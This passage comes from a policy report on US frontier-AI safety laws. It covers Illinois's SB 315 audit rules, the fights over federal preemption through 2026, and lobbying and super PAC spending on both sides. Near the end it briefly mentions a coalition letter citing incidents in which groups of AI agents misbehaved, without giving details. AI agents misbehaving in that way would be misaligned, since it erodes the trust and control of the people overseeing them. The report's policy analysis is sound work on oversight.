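The bill was one of eight AI bills in a package from Senate Democrats. Cunningham said that inaction in Washington and the laws in California and New York had motivated the senators, and that the three states would together cover about 40% of the American AI market, according to the Daily Herald's *Illinois Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate AI*. He also said they would go ahead despite federal threats, which might include withholding broadband money. White House pressure had just helped stop or shrink frontier bills in three Republican-led states, but Illinois Democrats had little reason to please President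 Trump.

*Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reported that at the first committee hearing, the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, said he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. The bill did set almost no requirements for who could do the job. Edly-Allen rewrote the clause within a week, drawing on requests from Senate Republicans, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency, which will administer the law.

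The table compares the first version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), with the text the Senate passed, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | 11 May | 21 May |
|---|---|---|
| Audits begin | 2027 | 2028 |
| Auditor's qualifications | None | Demonstrated competence, including work with experts in frontier AI safety |
| Auditor's independence | No detailed rules | No financial interest on either side, and no fee that depends on the result |
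| Limits on the auditor | None | Company may restrict copying and note-taking, or require the work to happen on its premises |
| Failures the report must describe | Any the auditor identifies | Material ones |
| Deadline for publishing | None | 30 days after the company receives the report |
| What state officials may read | Everything except what federal law protects | Company may also black out trade secrets and security details |
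| Federal rules a company may follow instead | Can replace only the incident-reporting rules | Can replace the whole act, but must include equivalent audits |

The audit amendments made the auditors better qualified and more independent, but they also let companies withhold more of the audit report from the state. That is a loss, because the attorney general now has to decide whether a company broke the law from a document the company has edited. News reports described the amendments mostly as clarifications.

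No public list shows who asked for which change. Curran's complaint presumably led to the rules on qualifications, and Anthropic had the most obvious interest in protecting trade secrets. The change in the last row of the table seems like one the Secure AI Project would want, because it prevents a federal standard without audits from substituting for the Illinois law. Congress could still override the act directly.

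Edly-Allen also briefly included a provision that trade groups had wanted in California. Under it, a developer would not have been responsible for versions of its model that unrelated companies created. The provision was in the amendment of 19 May (Illinois General Assembly, *Amendment to Senate Bill 315*, 2026) but was gone by the time the Senate voted two days later.

The Senate passed SB 315 52 to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May. All five opponents were Republicans, but Curran, also a Republican, became a co-sponsor. Pritzker signed the bill in Chicago on 6 July with Anthropic's representatives present.

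### What the two groups contributed

Wisor, of the Secure AI Project, testified in Illinois that three leading AI companies had reported that their own models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. His group asked for amendments, and Dougherty names him as one of the advocates who helped shape the bill.

Encode says it helped pass the law, but the main news reports on the negotiations don't mention the group. It may have worked privately or through allies, or it may have done little.

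### How an audit will work

From 1 January 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an auditor each year. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days before the requirement applies.

The company chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do for financial audits. This gives the auditor some reason to be lenient, since it will want its contract renewed. The ban on financial interests helps, but the act doesn't define the term, so it is unclear whether an accounting firm that also earns consulting fees from an AI company could audit that company.

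The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. It uses this to check whether the company has:

- published a safety framework and followed it;
- released the required report with each new model;
- sent the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally;
- avoided false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its own compliance.

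The act limits the audit to the section on frameworks, so an auditor doesn't have to check whether the company reported safety incidents to the state on time or retaliated against a whistleblower. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering all of the act's obligations.

In its report, the auditor says whether the company substantially complied, explains any material failures and recommends improvements. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for compliance have enough power to do their jobs. The company then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and sends the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the attorney general.

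A company that skips the audit faces the act's ordinary fines. A bad report carries no penalty of its own, though it would give the attorney general an obvious place to start investigating.

The public may not see any of these reports until 2029. The Illinois duty to publish and follow a framework also begins on 1 January 2028, so developers will have to operate under it for some time before auditors can check their compliance. The act sets no deadline for finishing the first audit.

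### The case for audits, and who might do them

Wisor told WIRED that AI companies currently "grade their own homework", a comparison California Assembly staff had made a year earlier. He expects that companies could hire one of the four big accounting firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. They might also turn to the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of small research organisations that includes METR, Transluce and Averi. The accounting firms know how to check whether a company follows its own procedures, while the research groups know far more about the models. The act lets an accounting firm qualify as an auditor by contracting with safety experts.

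At the signing, Wisor acknowledged to Dougherty that a company could follow its framework exactly and still release something risky. He wants outsiders to judge the models themselves, including whether they are ready for release.

Didech's 2025 bill would have partly addressed this problem by requiring the auditor to point out any passage in the safety plan that was too unclear to check. SB 315 has no such rule, so a company with a vague plan will probably pass its audit more easily.

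### The objections

Ninia Linero of the trade association TechNet complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. This is a serious problem because the act tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which accountants developed for financial statements. Still, many of the questions will be factual, such as whether a company ran a test it had promised to run, and auditors have until 2028 to agree on how to handle the questions that require judgment.

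On the morning of the House vote, the Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google and Andreessen Horowitz, asked legislators to reject the bill. Its chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, called the audit system "all liability and no standards". The "all liability" part is wrong, because only the attorney general can sue under the act and the fines are small for companies this size.

Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network said audits would be an expensive burden on startups with few or no lawyers. But the act requires a startup to get an audit only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, and a company that size can afford lawyers. Kudon also worried about small companies that adapt open models for uses such as medicine and law, according to Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026). The act might cover some of them, because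 it counts the computing that went into the original model, but they would only have to provide a short report on each model and report any incidents.

Kudon's complaint about consistency was better. He said the three states were supposed to follow the same framework, and Illinois was departing from it. However, his network had also complained about a patchwork of state laws when New York copied California's law almost word for word.

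### Why the audits survived in Illinois

OpenAI's support was probably the biggest difference from California. Anthropic endorsed both states' bills, but OpenAI had only declined to oppose California's SB 53. By spring 2026 OpenAI wanted several states to pass similar laws that would together form a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Requiring audits made the Illinois bill slightly less uniform with other states' laws, but OpenAI evidently found that acceptable. Because two of the main companies that would have to pay for audits supported the bill, TechNet couldn't claim to speak for the whole industry.

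Pritzker's support mattered at least as much. Newsom's office had helped negotiate a weaker SB 53, and Hochul spent six months on the RAISE Act before replacing most of it. But on the evening the Illinois House passed SB 315, Pritzker announced that he would sign it. He also had less to lose than Newsom, since the leading AI companies are based in California.

Speed also helped the audit requirement pass. California's audits were in SB 53 for about two months before Wiener removed them, which gave opponents time to lobby him and the governor. Opponents in Illinois had just over two weeks before the final vote, and legislators could concentrate on the audits because so much of the bill was already law elsewhere.

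### Does each law make the next one easier?

Didech's two attempts provide a rough test of Revanur's claim about the state laws. In 2025, before any state had acted, the Illinois audit bill got four no votes in a single committee and then died. In 2026, after California and New York had acted, nobody in the House voted against SB 315. Cunningham's comments also confirm that the earlier laws encouraged Illinois to act.

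But the earlier laws don't fully explain the votes, because other things had changed in the meantime. OpenAI had come to support state laws, and AI models had become more alarming. Both Didech and news reports on the bill mentioned Mythos, a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release to the public.

A precedent from California seems to help mainly in states whose leaders already want to regulate AI. It had no obvious effect in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee, where similar bills failed in the same few months. In a Republican-led state, a resemblance to California may even hurt a bill's chances.

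Where the precedent helps, each state has so far added something, as Illinois did with audits. Jonathan Iwry, who studies AI accountability at the University of Pennsylvania, told Schweikert that these modest standards could still be locked in as the long-term norm. New York and Illinois have already copied one of SB 53's worst provisions, which lets companies keep the theft of a model secret until someone has been hurt.

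## How have the groups fought federal attempts to override state laws?

Congress could cancel all three frontier laws with a single statute. Republican leaders tried and failed twice in 2025 to block state AI laws, and President Trump then issued an executive order against those laws. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) helped to organise the opposition, which talked far more about children, musicians and scam victims than about catastrophic risk. The groups' work got harder in 2026 because the newer federal bills would replace the state laws with real safety rules, while the earlier proposals offered no replacement.

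### The ten-year moratorium

In spring 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. No state had a frontier law yet, so the moratorium could have ended the groups' campaign before it produced one. The moratorium was the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

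Opponents of the moratorium came from across American politics. They included the Teamsters union, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals, according to CalMatters, and 40 state attorneys general, according to the consumer group Public Citizen. A Republican from South Carolina and a Democrat from South Dakota led a letter signed by 260 state lawmakers. On the populist right, Steve Bannon also campaigned against the moratorium, Nguyen reported in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*.

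Encode welcomed the lawmakers' letter with a statement that discussed deepfake pornography and scams aimed at older people but didn't mention bioweapons or AI escaping human control. This choice was sensible because the frontier laws were still only proposals, while states already had laws against deepfakes and scams that senators would be voting to suspend if they voted for the moratorium.

A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but under the Byrd Rule it can't contain policies that have little to do with taxes or spending. Senator Ted Cruz, who was steering the moratorium through the Senate, therefore made it a condition of federal grants. The final version would have lasted five years and applied to states that wanted part of a $500 million fund for AI infrastructure and broadband, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from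 Big Beautiful Bill* (2025).

The groups used this change against Cruz, warning that states with AI laws could lose money from the whole $42 billion federal broadband programme, not just the new fund, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). This gave rural Republican senators good reason to worry, even if they had no opinion about AI.

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the loudest Republican opponent, then agreed with Cruz on a weaker version of the moratorium. The groups quickly said it had a loophole that would end Tennessee's protections for children and artists. Blackburn backed out and joined two Democrats in a motion to delete the moratorium. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it, with even Cruz in favour.

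The victory was harder than the margin suggests. Common Sense Media said that only hours before the vote the moratorium had seemed likely to survive, and many senators probably switched sides once it was clearly going to lose.

Several organisations claim some of the credit for the Senate voting down the AI law moratorium. Encode says on its website that it "built and still run[s]" the coalition. MacKenzie wrote in *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill* that ARI helped to organise the 260 lawmakers and a group of more than 130 organisations. ARI also collected over 25,000 petitions and arranged a press conference for Republican state lawmakers. The Economic Security Project also took part, and after the vote its lobbyist Anna Aurilio said advocates were calling House Republicans to keep the moratorium from coming back. The groups seem to have done a lot of the organising,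 but they couldn't have succeeded without Republicans like Blackburn.

### The second attempt and a leaked order

Republicans tried again that autumn to pass preemption by adding it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. ARI says state lawmakers, parents, unions, faith leaders and whistleblowers spoke out against the plan. A group of House members wrote to the leaders of both chambers on 26 November, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Doris Matsui (2025). Congress left preemption out of the bill. McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026) gives this as the reason the administration turned to an executive order.

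A draft of that order had leaked in November. According to *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the draft named SB 53 and called it "complex and burdensome" and its concern about catastrophe "purely speculative". The draft also blamed such laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy". Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they cover, so the phrase may have been aimed at Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, as much as at the nonprofits.

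ARI's president, Brad Carson, called the draft "obvious overreach" and pointed out that the Senate had just rejected the same idea 99 to 1, according to MLex's *AI group blasts leaked draft White House order against US state AI* (2025).

### What the executive order told agencies to do

Trump signed the final order on 11 December 2025. The text, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives instructions to several parts of the government:

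- The attorney general must set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It may argue that they interfere with trade between states, conflict with existing federal regulations or are otherwise unlawful.
- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. The list must include any that make AI models alter truthful outputs, or that force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution.
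- The Commerce Department must also deny states with listed laws certain leftover broadband money, as far as federal law allows.
- Other agencies must consider attaching similar conditions to their grants. A state that already has such a law might have to promise not to enforce it while receiving the money.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
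- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when its ban on deceiving consumers overrides state laws that require changes to truthful outputs.

The final order names only one state law, Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" (unfair treatment by automated systems). It no longer mentions California's SB 53, but that law was still at risk. SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law, so the Commerce Department could list it for forcing companies to reveal information, and the FCC could replace its reporting rules. *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (California Governor's Office, 2025) counted the state's rules on frontier models and catastrophic harm among those under threat.

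The order's exception for child safety limits only what Trump's advisers may ask Congress to pass, although the law firm ZwillGen (2025) described it more broadly as a carve-out from "federal preemption efforts". The order does not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law or an agency from withholding money because of one. So when Encode and the Secure AI Project combined frontier rules with protections for children in three Republican-led states, they gave their bills a political defence but little legal protection.

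### How the groups answered

The groups mostly argued that a president can't override state laws alone, because an executive order isn't a law passed by Congress. The American Economic Liberties Project wrote in *Trump Administration Attempts to Bully States on Behalf of Big Tech* (2025) that such an order "can’t wipe out enacted state laws". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) similarly noted in *Executive Order Outlines Concepts of Plan for AI Regulation* that the order didn't identify any legal authority for the FCC to set a disclosure standard.

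ARI criticized the task force's main legal theory. The Constitution lets Congress regulate trade between states, and courts have sometimes struck down state laws that interfere with that trade even when Congress hasn't acted. Carson called the administration's reading of this rule "flimsy" and predicted that the order would "hit a brick wall in the courts", according to MacKenzie's *President Signs Preemption Executive Order*.

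Economic Security California Action made a more populist case. In Economic Security Project Action's *Trump's Executive Order Hands AI's Future to Big Tech Billionaires* (2025), Teri Olle defended SB 53 and objected that the order let a few chief executives decide how AI would affect everyone else. The group asked Congress to reject "any federal preemption" of state AI rules.

Legislators were more combative. Scott Wiener promised that if the administration tried to enforce the order, "we will see them in court", according to Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* (2025). Encode and the Secure AI Project kept promoting frontier bills in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee.

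### What came of the order

The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based on notifying people that a company is using AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have contributed to the replacement, but Colorado had already amended the law at least once.

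Carson's prediction about the courts remains untested. Broadband Breakfast's account of the year, published on 29 November 2026, mentions no federal suit against the frontier laws in California, New York or Illinois. That may be because these laws are harder to attack politically than Colorado's, which the administration could present as forcing ideology into AI models. The task force could still sue over them.

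The FTC has moved more slowly. In July it asked for comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's is invalid where it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law". Even if a court disagreed with EPIC, the FTC's theory would be hard to apply to a law that makes a company publish its safety plan, because the theory is about deceptive outputs.

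So far the White House has had more success against frontier bills by phoning Republican state legislators than by using anything in the order.

### How Encode holds the coalition together

Sneha Revanur told 80,000 Hours in May 2026 that Adam Billen runs monthly calls for Encode with hundreds of allies. Many of them have now worked together on several of these fights, which Revanur thinks matters more than outsiders realise. She said an ally that dislikes a line in a bill can phone Encode to ask about it, and will often accept the explanation because it trusts the people giving it.

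The trust between Encode and its partners has limits, so when partners ask Encode to support child-safety bills, Nathan Calvin checks them for conflicts with free speech. Encode could easily damage the coalition if it refused too often, or itself if it agreed every time.

Revanur also pointed out that it's much easier to unite people against something than for something. Encode's allies could all oppose a ban on state laws without agreeing on what those laws should contain. She thought the other side was harder to unite, because the White House, the technology companies and their trade associations all wanted preemption but couldn't agree on what to offer in return.

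That advantage was bound to shrink once a member of Congress made a serious offer, because the allies would then have to decide what to accept.

### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption usually begin with the cost of following many different state laws. In the executive order, Trump warned of "50 different regulatory regimes" that would be especially hard on startups. Doug Kelly of the Meta-backed American Edge Project told Axios after the 2025 vote that China would benefit if the United States overregulated its companies. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *After AI Executive Order, Taxpayer Watchdog Calls for Congressionally Enacted National AI* argues that a patchwork of state rules for earlier digital technologies cost businesses a lot without protecting consumers.

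This argument is fairly weak against frontier laws. The three existing laws are very similar, let companies satisfy some duties by following equivalent federal rules, and put most of their requirements on companies with over $500 million in revenue. The argument becomes stronger if every new state adds a new requirement, as Illinois did with audits.

A better argument for overriding state laws is that states are the wrong governments to regulate frontier AI. In its March 2026 proposal to Congress, the White House called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. A model that could help build a biological weapon is equally dangerous in Ohio and California, and the people who know most about such weapons work for the federal government.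 Revanur concedes much of this, telling 80,000 Hours that states often have less expertise and weaker security for the sensitive information that companies send them.

Both points are good reasons to want a federal law, but not to cancel state laws before one exists, which the 2025 moratorium would have done. EPIC thought the March proposal had the same fault and called it "light on protection".

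### The federal bills of 2026

Three proposals that year offered safety rules in exchange for overriding state laws. The table draws on Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Broadband Breakfast, and Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

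| Proposal | What states would lose | What the federal government would require |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (House draft, June) | Laws specifically about developing AI models, for three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protections and outside verification, with fines of up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill, July) | Power to put new duties on developers concerning risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Safety frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments |
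| Senate draft (September) | State AI laws, but no text published | Designing models to prevent catastrophes, with a government power to block unsafe releases |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the two House bills. Trahan's office said the June draft would "federalize" the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois and let state attorneys general enforce the new federal rules. Roll Call noted that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

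The draft was in some ways tougher than the state laws. Its fine of $1 million a day would soon exceed anything a company is likely to pay in California. But it would have prevented states from improving on the federal rules for three years. If AI could far surpass human ability by 2028, as Nikola Jurkovic believes, those three years would cover most of the period that matters.

ARI opposed the draft outright. Carson called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. His group had begun running advertisements in Massachusetts earlier that week, urging Trahan to oppose "a ban on state AI legislation". That phrase overstated what the draft did, since states could still have regulated how people and companies use AI. Safety groups argued, however, that the ban would reach further in practice than its wording suggested.

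Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI was friendlier to the draft. He praised it for addressing catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought it offered too little in return for preemption. He said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

The Institute for Law & AI, or LawAI, came closest to supporting a trade. It said Congress shouldn't pass the draft as written, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

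Encode's opposition to preemption was also conditional. About a week before the draft appeared, Revanur said opponents of preemption were "not going to come to the table" for anything weaker than the existing state laws. She wanted a federal law that went further than Illinois's and adequately funded the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models. Economic Security California Action, by contrast, had demanded six months earlier that Congress reject all preemption.

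### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill developed from the June draft (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, covers companies based partly on how much they spend on AI research and development. This could improve on the state laws, which mostly miss companies with little revenue, such as Safe Superintelligence.

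The bill's limits on states were much narrower than in the June draft. States would keep their laws protecting minors, their rules for businesses that use AI, their general consumer laws and their control over what state agencies buy. But they could no longer regulate risk transparency, audits or incident reporting, which are almost exactly the subjects that SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 cover.

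The bill put the frontier safety groups in an awkward position because it would override the state frontier safety laws they had backed but keep the state laws on deepfakes and chatbots they had helped to save. A parents' group could reasonably have decided that the bill gave it what it wanted.

Some people concerned about catastrophic risk supported the bill. A press release on Capitol Releases quoted one supporter who had worried about the June draft but called its successor the "strongest ai safety proposal to date". Another wanted to make sure that "state laws are not preempted until their federal replacements are ready". The bill bars only "new" state duties, but the second supporter evidently expected existing laws to be preempted too.

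### The Senate talks and the September letter

In September, Reuters reported that Cruz was negotiating a Senate bill with the majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Its sources were two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person who knew about the talks, and the terms may have changed since. According to Stan's summary of the terms, developers would be legally required to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court.

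The Senate draft offered the groups the kind of controls on dangerous releases that Newsom and Hochul had rejected. No state law has controls this strong, but the draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

Twenty organisations gave their answer on 16 September in a letter to the Senate, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published. They set three minimum conditions for any federal law:

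- The government, not the companies, must be able to set binding safety standards for advanced AI.
- Independent outsiders must evaluate the most advanced models, and companies must not be able to opt out.
- Federal rules must be a floor, so that states can add stronger ones.

Encode, the Secure AI Project, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security Project Action, ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI all signed. The Action Fund's signature is a little surprising because it had turned away from state bills. Alex Bores signed as an individual.

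The third condition would require even a federal law much stronger than Illinois's to let states go further, which rules out the trade that Revanur seemed willing to discuss in May. The groups called their conditions a minimum, but negotiators often do that at the start, and Encode or the Secure AI Project would find it hard to turn down a federal power to block releases.

The first condition goes well beyond the groups' own state laws, which let each company write its own safety framework. The Secure AI Project had defended that approach in Nebraska, arguing that most legislators lack technical expertise. The two positions can be consistent, since a federal agency could hire experts that a state legislature doesn't have. But the letter gives another reason for the condition, that AI companies had repeatedly broken the public's trust, and cites incidents that summer in which groups of AI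 agents had misbehaved.

Its language also differs greatly from that of 2025. The groups told senators that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks", and mentioned child safety only as another issue that deserved attention. Common Sense Media and the conservative Institute for Family Studies signed anyway, so at least some of the family groups stayed in the coalition after the FRONTIER Act offered to protect their laws.

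More than 130 organisations had joined the campaign against the moratorium, but far fewer signed this time. The unions, evangelicals and civil rights groups that CalMatters had named weren't on the new list. ARI may have asked fewer people, but the drop fits Revanur's comment about common enemies, since the signatories now had to agree on what a law should say.

### Where the fight stood in December 2026

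By early December, Congress still hadn't overridden any state AI law, and the groups' position had improved. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January. The paper predicts that the patchwork of state laws will continue but says a federal standard is possible.

On 19 November, Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act that calls for "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect people better than the federal one would survive and weaker ones would not. This is close to the groups' third condition but not identical, because it would still cancel some state laws. ARI's advertisements and the September letter may have influenced Trahan, but the election may have mattered more, since she no longer needs to offer Republicans as much to get a bill through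 the House.

A federal floor would lead to disputes over which laws are more protective. SB 53 might protect whistleblowers better than a federal law but have weaker audit rules, and a court might then have to decide whether to keep all, part or none of it. It is also unclear whether Obernolte, who supported the 2025 moratorium, will accept the change. To become law, the change would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house, and in March his administration asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development.

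## How does their spending compare with the tech industry's?

Meta and Google each spent more than $3 million on lobbying in California in 2025, probably far more than any sponsor of SB 53 could afford. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent roughly $200,000 or less, which a small nonprofit could match. In elections for Congress, the side that wanted stronger AI rules had spent nearly as much as its opponents by July 2026, but its main backer was Anthropic, not the nonprofits behind the state bills.

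### Lobbying in California

AI and cryptocurrency companies spent more than $39 million to influence California politics in 2025, according to CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics*. The oil and gas industry, usually one of the biggest spenders, spent about the same. Most of the tech money went to things other than lobbying, including campaign contributions and "behested payments", gifts a company makes to a nonprofit at a politician's request. The lobbying totals that CalMatters gives for six companies add up to only about $9 million. Meta alone spent nearly $30 million, mostly on political committees.

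Meta spent at least $4.6 million, far more than in any other year since it started lobbying in 2010. Google spent over $3.5 million, down from $10 million in 2024, when it was fighting AI regulation and a bill to fund journalism. OpenAI first lobbied in California in 2024, and Anthropic first reported doing so in 2025, the year it endorsed SB 53.

Google made one behested payment in 2025, of $10,000, at the request of Senator Scott Wiener in June, when SB 53 was before the Assembly. Wiener made the bill much tougher the next month, so if Google hoped to influence him, it had little success. Meta made 34 such payments, worth $1,245,000, at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom and other officials. Newsom's spokesperson said the payments had no influence on decisions.

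Trade groups spent less than the largest companies. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, found that TechNet and the Chamber of Progress each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying in the first half of 2025. Common Sense Media reported over $94,000, and the Tech Oversight Project's California branch reported $1,500. These totals leave out July to September, when most of the changes to SB 53 took place and lobbying probably peaked.

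The American Innovators Network also spent over $50,000 in three months on more than 90 digital ads about California politics. Over two dozen attacked a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan to protect children from chatbots, and dozens more attacked another of her AI bills. Lima-Strong mentions none aimed specifically at SB 53, though several warned against AI "red tape" in general.

Neither CalMatters nor Lima-Strong gives figures for the sponsors of SB 1047 and SB 53. Tax returns provide a rough upper limit for 2024, because a group can't have spent more on lobbying in California than it spent in total.

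### Lobbying in New York

The American Innovators Network seems to have spent more in New York than in California. Transformer found lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 for 2025. The network also spent over $100,000 on digital ads against the RAISE Act and other New York bills between June and early October. Google showed the network's ads more than six million times for almost $60,000, and Facebook showed others about two million times for a similar sum. Many people probably saw the same ad repeatedly, so the number of New Yorkers reached was much smaller.

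Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, concentrated their spending on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). Anthropic first registered to lobby in New York in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025). The Legislature had passed the RAISE Act the month before, so any lobbying Anthropic did on the bill after registering would have been about the amendments and Governor Kathy Hochul's decision whether to sign it.

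The table puts these sums beside what is known about the groups that favour regulation.

| Organisation | Period | Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2024 | $10 million | California lobbying | CalMatters |
| Google | 2025 | Over $3.5 million | California lobbying | CalMatters |
| Meta | 2025 | At least $4.6 million | California lobbying | CalMatters |
| OpenAI | 2024 | Nearly $140,000 | California lobbying | CalMatters |
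| OpenAI | 2025 | Over $155,000 | California lobbying | CalMatters |
| Anthropic | 2025 | Over $200,000 | California lobbying | CalMatters |
| TechNet | January–June 2025 | Nearly $200,000 | California lobbying | Lima-Strong |
| Chamber of Progress | January–June 2025 | Nearly $200,000 | California lobbying | Lima-Strong |
| American Innovators Network | January–June 2025 | $40,000 | California lobbying | Lima-Strong |
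| American Innovators Network | 2025 | Over $250,000 | New York lobbying contracts | Transformer |
| American Innovators Network | June–October 2025 | Over $100,000 | New York digital advertising | Transformer |
| Common Sense Media | January–June 2025 | Over $94,000 | California lobbying | Lima-Strong |
| TechEquity | 2025 | Nearly $200,000 | California issue advocacy | CalMatters |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 2024 | $2.39 million | All spending nationwide | Siviq |
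| Economic Security Project Action | 2024 | $3.6 million | All spending nationwide | Siviq |

In 2024 Google spent about four times as much on lobbying in California as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent on everything. But the Action Fund may well have outspent OpenAI on lobbying there, since OpenAI's California total was equal to about 8% of what the Action Fund paid outside lobbyists and other contractors that year.

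TechEquity, a nonprofit that wants more AI regulation, spent about as much in California in 2025 as Anthropic did. OpenAI and Anthropic chose to spend little, since both could afford far more. They may have relied on trade groups, or on direct access, since a governor's office will usually take a call from a leading AI company.

### Why a company's total can't be assigned to one bill

The San Francisco Public Press wrote that Anthropic spent $200,000 lobbying on SB 53. CalMatters gives almost the same figure for all of Anthropic's lobbying in California that year, so the Public Press seems to have attributed the company's whole total to one bill.

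California's lobbying reports don't split spending by bill. For example, Anthropic would file the same report whether it spent $40,000 on SB 53, by dividing its money equally among five bills, or $160,000, by putting four-fifths of it into SB 53.

The list of bills can also be misleading. California Target Book, a guide to the state's politics, shows that TechEquity's report for the first three months of 2025 named SB 1047 among at least 20 bills. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 the previous September, so TechEquity had probably copied the list from an older report. Attributing the whole sum to SB 1047 would mean counting money spent after the veto.

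Google's $10 million in 2024 has the same problem on a larger scale. Some of it went to the fight over SB 1047 and some to the fight over the journalism bill, which threatened Google's business much more directly, so Google did not spend the full $10 million to defeat SB 1047.

The sponsors' totals need the same caution, since they cover much besides state AI bills.

### Lobbyists who worked for both sides

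In 2024 several lobbyists at one firm reportedly represented OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund at the same time. The two clients disagreed about SB 1047, though they may have hired the firm for other work. In Nebraska, Encode and the Secure AI Project later used the same lobbying firm as Apple.

Outside lobbyists usually have many clients and sell their knowledge of a legislature, so working for a client doesn't mean they believe in its cause. The number of lobbyists on each side is a poor measure of strength, because one person may be counted on both sides and someone registered for Google may spend most of the year on tax or privacy. A large company still benefits from employing so many lobbyists, because one of them will almost certainly notice a new bill before it gets far.

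### The two super PAC networks

A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. Leading the Future, the largest one set up by people in the AI industry, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors.

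Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that Leading the Future and its affiliates had announced raising a total of more than $140 million. That summer, Citation Needed, a publication by the writer Molly White that tracks federal filings, found $75.8 million for the group's three super PACs. The difference may be promised donations, or money held by Build American AI, an affiliated 501(c)(4).

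The network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept. Leading the Future didn't respond to The Intercept.

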